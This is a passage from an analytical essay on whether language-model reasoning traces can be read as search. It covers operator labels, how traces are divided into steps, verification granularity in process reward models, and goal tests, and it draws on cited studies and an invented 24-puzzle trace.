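Defining operators this carefully for each task is slow, and many researchers label sentences by their role in the reasoning instead. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, let a program find the labels. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight sets of problems covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The program looks at the first three words of each sentence and keeps openings that occur in at least 100 traces and three of the problem sets, provided that all three words are common. This left 5,464 openings. An embedding model and k-means then sorted them into seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators:

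| Operator | Typical openings | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starts a new piece of thinking |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Refers to facts or given information |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | Considers a possibility |
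| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | Identifies a requirement |

A passage runs from one of these openings to the next and takes its label from the first. To test the labels, Lee and colleagues asked three language models to classify 350 passages, 50 from each group. The models matched the labels 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The test partly measures phrase matching, because the models had a list of twelve typical openings for each group, and each passage begins with an opening from its group. Lee and colleagues had also used one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help choose the number of groups, trying six to eleven and picking the number that agreed best with its judgments.

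*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a theory instead. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld divided recordings of students solving unfamiliar mathematics problems into episodes: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. The paper added Monitor, for remarks such as "But wait, hold on." Annotators applied these seven labels to 3,087 sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had written about 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. They also labelled the 915 paragraphs as General, Explore or Verify, since a model may, for instance, write a planning sentence while checking an answer.

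On a held-out 30% of the data, GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on 80.5% of sentence labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.764. On the whole corpus, the reported accuracy with the same type of prompt was only 68.1%. About half the disagreements were sentences that GPT-4.1 labelled Verify and the annotators didn't. This is understandable, because a sentence that checks a calculation can look exactly like one that does it for the first time. In the invented trace, 6 × 4 = 24 is a check in line 11 only because the solver has already given the answer.

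In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025) use similar categories but call them states. The six states are initialization, deduction, augmentation (such as recalling a fact, trying an example or planning), uncertainty, backtracking and conclusion. GPT-4o-mini labelled traces from three models on contest mathematics and science questions. Two people reviewed a tenth of the labels, and Shahariar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89. They present the result as a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state in response to inputs, which here are the passages of text.

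Deduction and backtracking are odd choices for states. Waterman and Newell use operators to deduce things, and backtracking is a choice of node. So the established terms "state", "operator" and "choice of node" can all describe the same sentence.

### Whether a label determines the next state

We can test any of these schemes by asking how much a label narrows down the next state when we already know the current one. If the current state is {4, 4, 10}, "subtract 4 from 10" leads only to {4, 6}. "Subtract" allows three next states, since the result could also be {0, 10} or, with negative numbers, {−6, 4}. Li, Zhang and colleagues' label Implement would cover any arithmetic step, which allows ten. An operator type without its numbers therefore narrows down the next state less than an application does, and Implement narrows it down even less.

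"Verify" doesn't determine the next state. The solver might confirm that 13 − 9 is 4 and continue from {4, 4, 10}, or find a mistake and return to the original numbers. If the state is the solver's knowledge, the next state also depends on what the solver checks and finds. Requiring that checking never change the remaining numbers would make the next state certain, but it wouldn't distinguish "verify" from a filler word like "hmm", which also leaves the numbers unchanged.

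Similarly, we can't tell which goal to add to the state just from knowing that a sentence is a plan. Line 8 would probably count as a plan, but so would "I'll try subtracting something from 10."

The labels in *ReasonOps* don't determine the next state either. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model looks for the integer roots of x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0. "Grounding" marks the sentence that substitutes 1 for x, but the label would presumably be the same for any other number. "Constraining" marks a sentence that changes the problem by factoring the polynomial, but the label doesn't indicate the factoring. "Backtracking" marks a decision to double-check some arithmetic and then a remark that the equation should have four roots, neither of which returns to an abandoned state.

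This is typical of the label. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 1,294 instances of "backtracking" on difficult science questions. It classified 85.4% as re-checking a single calculation or claim, 12.8% as reopening part of the problem, and only 1.6% as giving up the overall approach. Some of the re-checks may have corrected errors, which could count as going back one step, but a coder can't treat every "wait" as a return to an earlier state.

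Shahariar and colleagues' labels work no better as states. Their rules allow five of the six labels, all except initialization, to follow deduction, augmentation, uncertainty or backtracking. The rules therefore exclude very little, and most of the information is in how often one label follows another. "Deduction" also doesn't specify what the solver has deduced, so two traces about entirely different problems could both be in this state, which fails the textbook criterion.

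A label can still be part of an operator if it comes with enough content to determine the result, which Plan and Verify lack. ARBOR's labels are no more specific, but its program also has the content of each step and the node it belongs to, which is enough to update the tree. Similarly, Waterman and Newell's "work on column 2" leads to a definite conclusion once we know the digits and the carry.

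### What the labels are good for

Schoenfeld was more interested in how students managed their work than in their individual moves. He found that many students failed despite knowing the relevant mathematics, often because they started exploring as soon as they read the problem. Labels such as Read, Analyze and Explore can reveal this pattern without specifying what the student explored. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that implementation tended to follow planning in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

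Labels can also help predict whether an answer is right. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the sequences of labels alone. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same problem, it ranked the correct one higher with a probability of 0.701, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.801 on AIME problems, and 0.664 across all problems when the network saw only the first half of each trace. Counting passages that begin with "wait" gave 0.600, and asking the model that wrote the trace whether it was correct gave 0.512.

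Part of this success may come from recognizing which model wrote the trace, since all 12 models attempted each problem and some are presumably better than others. Another of Lee and colleagues' programs, which used the opening phrases as well as the labels, identified the right model 79.9% of the time, and they acknowledge that the label frequencies partly reflect the tendencies of particular models. The grading may also contain errors. Lee and colleagues list the trace about integer roots as incorrect, but it ends with 1 and −2, which are the equation's only integer roots.

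The labels' relation to correctness also varies with problem difficulty. Lee and colleagues group Initiating, Inferring, Constraining and Grounding as "committal", and the other three as "reflective". On easy problems, the share of committal labels exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces but only 7.5 in incorrect ones. On hard problems, this gap differed little between correct and incorrect traces, and the difference was not statistically significant. This shows something about how models write when a problem is easy for them, but not whether they chose their next move by comparing alternatives.

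### The model as a single successor function

Sharon treats the language model itself as the successor function, which on this view makes such sorting unnecessary. The model takes the text so far and generates a next thought. Its output is random, so expanding the same state again may give different successors. In *A\*-Decoding*, the successors are also random, but the choice of which state to visit next is deterministic. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) contrasts such open-ended actions with deliberately designed ones, such as the subtasks of a larger task.

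Counting every continuation as a step works for essays and diagnoses, where nobody has a list of legal operations, and it accurately describes how programs such as Tree of Thoughts use a model. It also removes the need to decide whether "wait" is an operator.

But the function now has an enormous number of possible outputs. Sharon estimates this number as the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the thought's length. With 50,000 tokens and a thought of 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴ possible successors, so a program can only sample a few. A conventional search of the 24 puzzle can try every legal move and prove that some sets of four numbers have no solution. If a program that samples thoughts finds no solution, it may not have sampled the right thought.

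This definition also leaves out preconditions. The model can write "13 − 9 = 4" when only 4 and 6 are left, and the result still counts as a valid successor. Sharon therefore has the outside program filter the proposals. The program can check whether a proposal is the right kind of action, which "13 − 9" always is, and whether the action is possible in the current situation, which requires a simulator or some other way of tracking the puzzle. The second check restores the preconditions that the single function left out.

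The view also makes it harder to explain why the solver takes a particular step. In means-ends analysis, which Anderson considers the most important human method, the solver finds a difference between the current state and the goal and looks for an operator that would reduce it. This requires knowing what each operator changes. A single function that produces some continuation doesn't specify a change to compare with that difference, so we can't use it to distinguish a solver that subtracts 9 from 13 because it needs a 4 from one that tries subtractions at random.

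*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) takes a position between the two views. After each step, a program randomly picks one of eight opening words, including "Thus", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the model writes the next step starting with that word. The paper calls these words reasoning operators. If states are prefixes, adding "Wait" has an exact result, the same text with "Wait" at the end. But the model still writes the rest of the step, so "Wait" doesn't determine the next partial solution any more than Verify does. Because the program chooses the word, a researcher can start from one prefix many times and compare what the model does after "Wait" with what it does after "Thus". Labels applied to finished traces don't allow this comparison, because the model may have written "Wait" only where something had already gone wrong.

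The two views are compatible when the task has known operations. In Yao and colleagues' version of the 24 puzzle, each thought is one arithmetic operation, so the model can sample the steps and a coder can sort them into additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. An essay may have no such list of operations, and calling the model a successor function doesn't provide one.

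## How finely to divide a trace

An analyst has to divide a trace into passages before labeling any of them as an operator or a check. The size of these passages, called the grain, largely determines how deep and broad the resulting tree is.

### One trace at six grains

We can make a tree from the lines of the invented trace by attaching each line to the earlier line it continues. Line 1 restates the task, so it is the root. Lines 2 and 5 attach to line 1, lines 3 and 4 to line 2, and lines 6 and 7 to line 5. Lines 8 to 12 follow line 7 one after another. The table compares this tree with the trees for other units. Depth is the number of steps from the root to the farthest unit, and an endpoint is a unit with no later unit attached to it.

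| Unit | Number | Tree | Depth | Most branches at one point | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | about 150 | A single chain | about 150 | 1 | 1 |
| Line | 12 | Splits at lines 1, 2 and 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Operation | 10 | Splits at the start and after each opening move | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Complete candidate (26, 18, 28, 24) | 4 | Four branches from the start | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Opening move (13 − 9, 10 − 4) | 2 | Two branches from the start | 1 | 2 | 2 |
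| Whole trace | 1 | One step from question to answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coarsest and finest ways to divide a trace both fail to show any alternatives. If the whole trace is one step, all the failed attempts are inside that step, and if each token is a step, the trace contains only the tokens the model picked.

Some lines contain two operations and others contain none, so a line isn't consistently larger or smaller than an operation. The tree of lines is more than twice as deep as the tree of operations, mainly because the solver wrote down a plan and a check.

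The number of endpoints varies less than depth or breadth. It is four whether the trace is divided into lines, operations or candidates, and it falls only when a unit is large enough to contain more than one attempt, or when the analyst doesn't record where the solver went back.

### The arithmetic of joining steps

Suppose every state has b successors and every path takes d steps, so the tree has b^d endpoints. If we join every k steps into one (and k divides d), the depth becomes d/k and the branching becomes b^k. The number of endpoints stays the same:

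(b^k)^(d/k) = b^d

With b = 2 and d = 6, there are 64 endpoints, whether we describe the path to each as six two-way choices, two eight-way choices or one 64-way choice. But the number of states, including the root, falls from 127 to 73 and then to 65. At each missing state, a solver could have judged a partial result and dropped everything below it.

In the 24 puzzle, four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has up to six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. This gives at most 36 options for the first move, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, or 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. (Gandhi and colleagues get 1,152 because they count only one difference and one quotient per pair.) We can treat each sequence as three steps or as a single choice among 3,888. A solver who rules out one opening move eliminates 108 sequences at once, but a solver who checks only finished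 expressions has to reject them one by one.

In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same arithmetic with a monkey at a typewriter. If the typewriter has A keys and a perfect checker examines each block of g characters, the monkey needs about A^g tries per block. With 26 keys, a six-letter word takes about 156 tries if the checker examines every letter, and about 309 million if it examines only the whole word.

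The formula applies when every joined path remains an option, but programs that take large steps usually consider only a few of them. In *Subgoal Search for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, a trained network proposes positions several moves ahead, and a best-first search chooses among them. The method worked well on Sokoban, Rubik's Cube and proofs of inequalities. Branching stays manageable because the network leaves out most of the b^k positions, though it could also leave out one that is needed to reach a solution.

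### Macro-operators

A joined step of this kind is called a macro-operator. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) defines it as a sequence of a problem's primitive operators. In the 24 puzzle, for instance, "subtract within one pair, then within the other" could be a macro that leads directly from {4, 9, 10, 13} to {4, 6}. If the coder lists it as an operator, the solution takes two steps instead of three.

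Korf's example is the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, for which every known method requires undoing some earlier progress. A macro can disturb pieces that are already in place, provided it puts them back by the end. A coder would therefore see steady progress when recording whole macros, but repeated setbacks when recording every turn.

Korf measures the length of solutions in primitive moves, so programs with different macros are still comparable. Prose has no primitive moves to count. If a trace contained only the line "(10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24", a coder could count three operations or one macro, and couldn't tell from the line whether the solver had considered the operations separately.

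### Ways of cutting the text

Researchers usually divide traces by a simple rule. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the main rules and finds no consensus on what a step is. A single sentence is often too small a unit, since a step in mathematics may take several. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead gives each step roughly the same number of tokens, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation. The method also caps the number of steps and makes each step longer when a trace is too long. This cap would limit the depth of any tree built from the steps.

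According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of studies divide traces at double line breaks. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested this rule on 200 breaks from each of two datasets. Three language models voted on whether the meaning changed. It changed at 33.5% of the breaks in one dataset and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% at points within a step. So the rule seldom misses a change of meaning, but roughly 70% of its boundaries don't mark one.

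*StepWiser* (2025) describes a typical error of this kind, in which an explanation is in one unit and its equation is in the next. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the mismatch as especially acute in code. *Reasoning Jury* cuts only at line breaks that follow the end of a sentence, to reduce such errors.

The layout of a trace also depends heavily on the model's training examples, as *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out. Two models could therefore reason the same way but produce trees of different depths because one writes shorter paragraphs.

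Marker words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are an imperfect guide to where the reasoning changes direction. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to use "But" as filler. A solver can also change direction without using a marker. The invented trace contains three failed attempts and a success, but none of the words on that paper's list. Under the rule in *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), a trace without markers is a single unit, so all four attempts would count as one thought.

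*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests its own list of markers on 545 traces about difficult science questions. The paper's program merges any piece shorter than 100 characters with the next one, and produced about 62 units per trace. In a comparison with GPT-5 Mini's division, 91.5% of the units matched, 8.4% were too large and fewer than 0.1% were too small. GPT-5 Mini had also helped to choose the markers, so the two divisions aren't fully independent. Still, the program's errors were almost all oversized units, whereas line breaks tend to produce units that are too small. Since "So" is one of the markers, the program would probably cut the invented trace once, just before line 8, and leave all three failures in the first unit.

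An analyst can also ask a language model to divide the trace by meaning. *Reasoning Jury* warns that the boundaries change from one run to the next and that the model may alter the text while dividing it. Banfi and colleagues tried several methods based on embeddings, but none gave stable boundaries, and the groupings often followed sentence length and stock phrases more than the reasoning. *StepWiser* trains the model that writes the trace to mark its own steps, which gives fewer and more complete units but can't be done for a trace that already exists.

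*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have done little to test these rules, and checks its findings against other ways of dividing a trace. A study that reports depth or branching needs the same check, because those measures depend more directly than most on how the trace is divided.

### What happens when the step size varies

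Dividing a finished trace more or less finely changes only its description. But when an outside program runs the search, the size of the steps affects the search itself, because the program can drop or branch a solution only at the end of a step.

Such programs often use a process reward model, which scores the steps of an unfinished solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that a model that scores only the complete response is a special case of a process reward model, in which the whole response is one step.

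Chen and colleagues varied g, the number of steps between scores, using double line breaks to separate steps. The program scores several candidates, keeps the best ones, extends each without branching for g − 1 steps, and then generates alternatives for one more step. With g = 1, this is beam search. When g is the length of the whole solution, the method becomes Best-of-N, which generates complete solutions and picks the one with the best score.

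The best g depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three generators, did best on the MATH-500 problems with g = 3, about 4% better than with g = 1. It also reached 88% accuracy with roughly a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with g = 1. Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best with g = 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model needs less frequent checks than a weak one because it can write longer stretches without going wrong.

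They also found that more than half of the score differences across two steps were below 1% of the score range, and concluded that the usual steps are too small. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measures how often a model reaches the right answer from successive points in a trace, and similarly finds that this rate tends to stay the same across many steps, because progress often takes several steps. It therefore bases its reward on the next significant change within a few steps.

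The evidence doesn't point to one best size. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that a larger computing budget favours finer checks, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it usually favours coarser ones. The analysis assumes that finer checking is more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect it can be less accurate, because a score for half an argument may be mostly noise.

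They agree that harder problems call for finer checks, at least within MATH-500. But on the still harder AIME problems, Chen and colleagues' models tended to do better with coarser checks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried dividing traces by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and found that none of its step-level rewards gave a useful training signal on either of its datasets.

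### A tree of text segments

A tree can look like a search tree even though its nodes aren't states. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) built trees from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote for three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, filling in missing code, and translating code between languages. They chained two or three programs together to make the tasks harder.

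The paper describes a rule that merges neighbouring sentences based on marker words, length and code boundaries, although elsewhere it attributes the division to language models. A language model then links each segment to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing.

In their printed example, one segment ends with the name of a function and the next begins with "does", so the boundary splits a sentence. In another segment, the solver only notes that there are two functions. If the task is to predict a program's output, a state would have to include the values of the variables and the line that runs next, and neither segment changes these. A contrast between two segments also doesn't necessarily mean that the solver tried two operations from the same state, since in the later segment the solver could just be correcting a misreading.

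Such trees may still help to predict whether an answer is right. Fang and colleagues' classifiers, which used features of the text as well as the tree, were correct 65% to 89% of the time. On the simplest output-prediction tasks, the classifier for DeepSeek-R1 was 88% accurate, but the model solved 94% of the problems, so always predicting success would probably have done better. The evidence is stronger for QwQ-32B on the simplest fill-in tasks, because the model solved 49% of the problems and the classifier was 79% accurate.

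Fang and colleagues found that deep trees were a better sign than heavily branched ones on the translation tasks. This finding is about trees of segments cut by their method. The most important feature in the DeepSeek-R1 classifier for these tasks was average segment length, which a different cutting rule would change.

### Proposals for a natural grain

Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a thought should be small enough for the model to generate varied and promising options, but big enough for it to evaluate their prospects. A token is usually too small to evaluate, and a whole book is too big to generate coherently. They therefore made each thought a few words for crosswords, an equation for the 24 puzzle, and a writing plan for a short passage.

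For the 24 puzzle, their results support this choice. When GPT-4 wrote its solutions straight through, about 60% had already failed after the first operation, so a check at that point could catch many of the failures. But the rule depends on the model, and a thought that was too big for GPT-4 in 2023 may suit a later one. The rule also assumes that a designer is building the search. Yao and colleagues note that ordinary chain-of-thought text leaves the size of a thought ambiguous.

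*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the difficulty of the steps to decide how finely to divide reasoning. In its mathematical model, each state is an assertion. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect assertions of roughly the same meaning into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare and lead from one cluster to another. A coarser description, the meta-chain, has one state per cluster.

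Suppose there are K clusters of about M assertions each, and the reasoner takes an available hard step with probability about ε. It is at an assertion with a hard step out of the cluster about 1/M of the time, so leaving a cluster takes about M/ε steps and solving the problem takes about KM/ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 clusters of 100 assertions and ε = 1/100,000, solving the problem takes about 100 million steps. A smaller model trained on the moves between clusters needs a number of steps proportional to K, however rare the hard steps were originally.

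This would give a principled place to cut, but the model assumes that the next assertion depends only on the current one, whereas line 10 of the invented trace draws on three earlier lines. Rare steps also aren't always hard, because a cluster can contain unlikely steps. To tell the two apart, Kim and colleagues' algorithm starts many walks from the same assertion, maps the cluster and then detects steps that leave it. They also prove a limit on what a learner can do with only local information, and a single finished trace provides even less. They call their model a toy and don't test it on real traces. The model also doesn't always yield a single grain, since a footnote allows a hierarchy of clusters.

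A third possibility is to cut where the reasoner judges or abandons something. *Learning by Discovering Macros in Puzzle Solving* does this for a search program, dividing its moves into macros at peaks in its evaluation function. Those cuts are well defined because the program computes a score for each position, whereas a trace contains only the verdicts that the model writes down. In the invented trace, these are "too big", "too small", "no" and the final check, which give one unit for each of the four candidates.

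But when the solver writes "Start again" in line 5, it abandons the opening move 13 − 9, which covers two candidates, without judging the move itself. The solver therefore makes decisions at two levels of detail, and no division into equal units captures both. This approach also assumes that the solver's decisions appear in the text, but most of the abandonments that ARBOR found had no switch word.

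Even so, this grain suits the study of search better than the other two. Yao and colleagues' rule helps a designer build a search, and Kim and colleagues' clusters locate the difficult steps, but neither identifies the options this solver considered and rejected. An analyst who wants to count those options has to accept units of different sizes, and can't compare the depth of the resulting tree with that of a tree built from a trace cut at line breaks.

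## What the missing goal test does to the claim that a trace is search

A coder who divides the invented trace at its verdicts assumes that when the solver writes "too big" or "no", it has compared a result with the goal, and that the comparison affects what it does next. A search needs such comparisons as well as states and operators. But a trace contains only the words, and a solver can write "no" without comparing anything.

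### Goal tests, evaluations, stopping rules and the word "check"

In the 24 puzzle, the attempts that end in 26, 18 and 28 all fail the goal test, which treats them alike.

An evaluation function would rank them. Ranked by distance from 24, the best is 26, then 28, then 18. This ranking is useless because no numbers are left to combine with these results, but ranking earlier states can help a solver decide where to continue. In Yao and colleagues' scheme, {4, 6} should be rated "sure", since 6 × 4 is 24. It still fails the goal test because the solver hasn't done the multiplication yet.

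A language model often performs both functions in Tree of Thoughts programs, so the programs can easily merge them, as Sharon notes some do. For a story, the goal test is often a minimum score on a continuous scale of quality, so one rating can both rank the drafts and accept one of them. The model may also score the same story differently the next time. The functions are easier to separate when a program can compute whether an answer is right, or a simulator can carry out a plan.

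The stopping rule is whatever ends the reasoning. That may be a passed goal test, but a trace also ends when it reaches a token limit or when the model, for some other reason, generates the token that closes its reasoning.

"Check" has yet another meaning in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which uses a language model to pick out the reflective steps in a trace. A step counts only if the reasoning model refers explicitly to its own reasoning, as in "I should check". Steps that mainly calculate don't count. Line 3 of the invented trace applies the goal test when it works out 26 and rejects it, but it would probably not count as reflective. A step that announced a check would count even if the model never carried it out.

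### The argument

These distinctions lead to an argument against reading search off the shape of a trace:

1. In a search, the solver tests or ranks states, and the result governs what it does next.
2. Free text specifies no test, so the reader infers one from phrases such as "too big".
3. A solver can write such phrases without their affecting what follows.
4. So branches and returns alone don't show that a trace is search.

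The first premise requires very little. Breadth-first search explores in a fixed order and uses its goal test only to decide whether to stop. Some processes don't use a goal test even for that. A program could combine available numbers at random, write "no" after every complete attempt without checking the result, jump back to a random earlier state, and quit after three attempts. It could by chance produce the same tree as the one in lines 2 to 6. A coder would find the same three attempts and two returns, even though the target of 24 had no effect on what the program did.

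If the argument works, the shape of a trace isn't enough to establish that the trace is a search, though it may still be one.

### Searching without a goal test

Someone could object to the first premise that many programs search without a goal test. A program looking for the shortest route through 50 cities, for example, can't tell from a route whether a shorter one exists, so it keeps the shortest it has found and stops when its time runs out. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives the example of chess. The best move is well defined in principle, but no program can calculate far enough to identify it, so programs choose the move that maximizes an approximate evaluation function, even though that move can lose the game.

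Some Tree of Thoughts programs also apply no goal test during their search. Sharon assumes that such a program stops at a depth limit or at the end of the text, and that the result is checked afterwards. For three of the twelve implementations he lists, that check compares the result with a reference answer, which the program can't consult while searching.

All of these programs evaluate, however. They compare route lengths, score chess positions or rate partial solutions, and use the result to determine what to keep or where to continue. If the route program kept a random route instead of the shortest, it would only be listing routes. The first premise therefore still holds, because ranking can satisfy it in place of a goal test. A trace with no goal test can also qualify as search. A solver that compared two outlines for an essay and developed the better one would be searching, even if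 it couldn't tell when the essay was finished.

### Tasks that supply a test

The second premise is too broad as it stands, because some tasks do specify a test. The prompt of the 24 puzzle contains one, and lines 11 and 12 state both of its conditions, the value and the use of each number. What the text leaves unspecified is when the solver applies the test. Lines 3, 4 and 6 mention only the value. (A coder who tracks the remaining numbers doesn't need the other condition, since three legal moves always use each number once.)

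Simon lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a goal test, meaning a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and a process that a machine could use to apply it. The General Problem Solver, an early search program, couldn't start work without a description of the solution or a test for it, whereas a language model will start writing without either.

Simon's contrasting example is an architect who designs a house without copying a standard plan. At the start, there is no definite criterion for a good design, and the architect can't list the possible structures and materials. The architect can use models and drawings to predict only some of the finished building's properties. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

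A problem can have some of these features and lack others. Finding a proof in formal logic has an excellent goal test, a mechanical proof checker. But a person looking for the proof may reason by analogy or work backward from unproved formulas, and nobody can list all such moves beforehand. In chess, choosing a single move is fairly well structured, but playing a whole game isn't, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon concludes that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Most problems start out ill structured, and someone then formalizes them for a solver.

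In the same year, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) drew a much sharper distinction, between the "wicked" problems of social policy and the "tame" problems that science has learned to handle. A wicked problem has no stopping rule and no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Simon, by contrast, saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems require new kinds of problem-solving processes.

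The second premise is strongest for these tasks. If a trace about a house contains "the kitchen is too dark", the solver introduced that criterion itself and may drop it two paragraphs later. A reader can confirm that 26 is too big in the 24 puzzle, but the only evidence that the solver has a criterion for the kitchen is whether it applies that criterion consistently.

### Tests that are not in the text

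A solver might also apply a test without writing it down. Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in six open reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). They cut traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and had another language model judge whether the answer in each chunk was correct. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict that judgment from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the chunk. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three sets of mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The hidden states also carried some information about an answer before the model had written it.

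When Zhang and colleagues used the probe to end the reasoning once an answer looked reliable, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but make poor use of it. If they are right, the network contains the information a goal test would need, but this information doesn't reliably determine when the model stops.

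A successful probe is weak evidence of a goal test, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can do well by recognizing hard questions. When the study controlled for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to comparisons between answers to different questions, but they still helped to separate two answers to the same question. A property that a probe can read also may not affect what the model writes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore treats probe results as only predictive evidence unless a causal experiment supports them.

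In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on a model with only 3 million parameters. They trained it on written searches for a version of Countdown, in which the word BACK marks each return to an earlier state. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But pushing the hidden states in the direction associated with correctness did not consistently produce more correct answers. In one of the better settings, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

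This result doesn't rule out an internal test. A goal test recognizes solutions, so forcing it to return "true" wouldn't make a wrong answer right. We would instead expect a solver with a rigged test to stop too early or fail to backtrack. Nwadike and colleagues found that the interventions changed trace length and how often the model backtracked, but not in a consistent direction.

The best evidence for an internal test comes from another Countdown model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that lists attempts one after another and marks each "this works" or "not" followed by the target number. Of the model's 576 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, they found 33 that attended to the target number when the model had found a solution.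 In 300 puzzles the model had solved, they switched off just three of these 33 heads whenever it was about to mark an attempt. The model then almost always rejected its correct solutions and kept trying.

Here the comparison with the target does govern what comes next, as the first premise requires. The researchers don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. In a larger, general reasoning model, switching off a much bigger set of heads mostly caused a temporary mistake, in which the model rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Countdown is also an unusually easy case, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers.

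Training also uses a checker. Lee, Sun and colleagues' model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. But this checker examines an answer only after the trace has ended, and it is absent when someone later uses the model. The reward may favour models that test their own attempts, but it also favours models that get the answer right the first time. The solver also has no access to the checkers that researchers use in their analyses, such as the program in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) that marks the first sentence of a trace at which a correct answer can be extracted.

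### Four variants of the example

Small changes to the invented trace show how the parts of a search can come apart.

Suppose we delete lines 11 and 12, so that the trace ends with the answer in line 10 and no written check of it. The value is still right by construction, because the solver noted in line 7 that 6 × 4 is 24 and then built the two factors. The solver also stops at its first correct expression, after rejecting three wrong ones, as a solver that applied the goal test would. The only information missing from the text is that each number appears once.

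Next, suppose the trace stops at 28, after line 6. It still has three attempts, two returns and three verdicts. If it stopped at a token limit, it lacks only a solution, and we could call it an unfinished search. But if the solver gives (10 − 4) + 9 + 13 as its answer, it has written "no" and accepted the result anyway, so the trace lacks any connection between the verdict and what the solver does.

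In the third variant, the solver finds 24 and checks it, but passing the test no longer ends the reasoning. The solver continues with 13 + 9 = 22, 22 + 10 = 32, and 32 − 4 = 28. This would make sense if the task asked for every solution, or if the solver doubted its own check. But if it then answers with the expression for 28, the test has affected neither when the solver stopped nor what it answered.

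Finally, suppose the solver gets to 15 in line 6, writes "Check: 15 + 13 = 24, correct", and stops. The check is wrong, because the sum is 28. But the solver still stops after judging that the check succeeded, as a search program with a bug in its goal test would. There is therefore more reason to call this trace a search than the one in which the solver wrote "no" and answered anyway, even though both give the same wrong expression.

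That claim is still uncertain, because the solver might have been about to stop anyway and written "correct" only because solutions tend to end that way. To find out, we would have to change the verdict and see whether that changes what the solver writes next, as researchers have tested traces of a board game by removing passages.

### Whether written checks change the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change an answer after proposing it. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had a language model mark every line that reached a candidate answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted the text between two successive candidates as a reflection.

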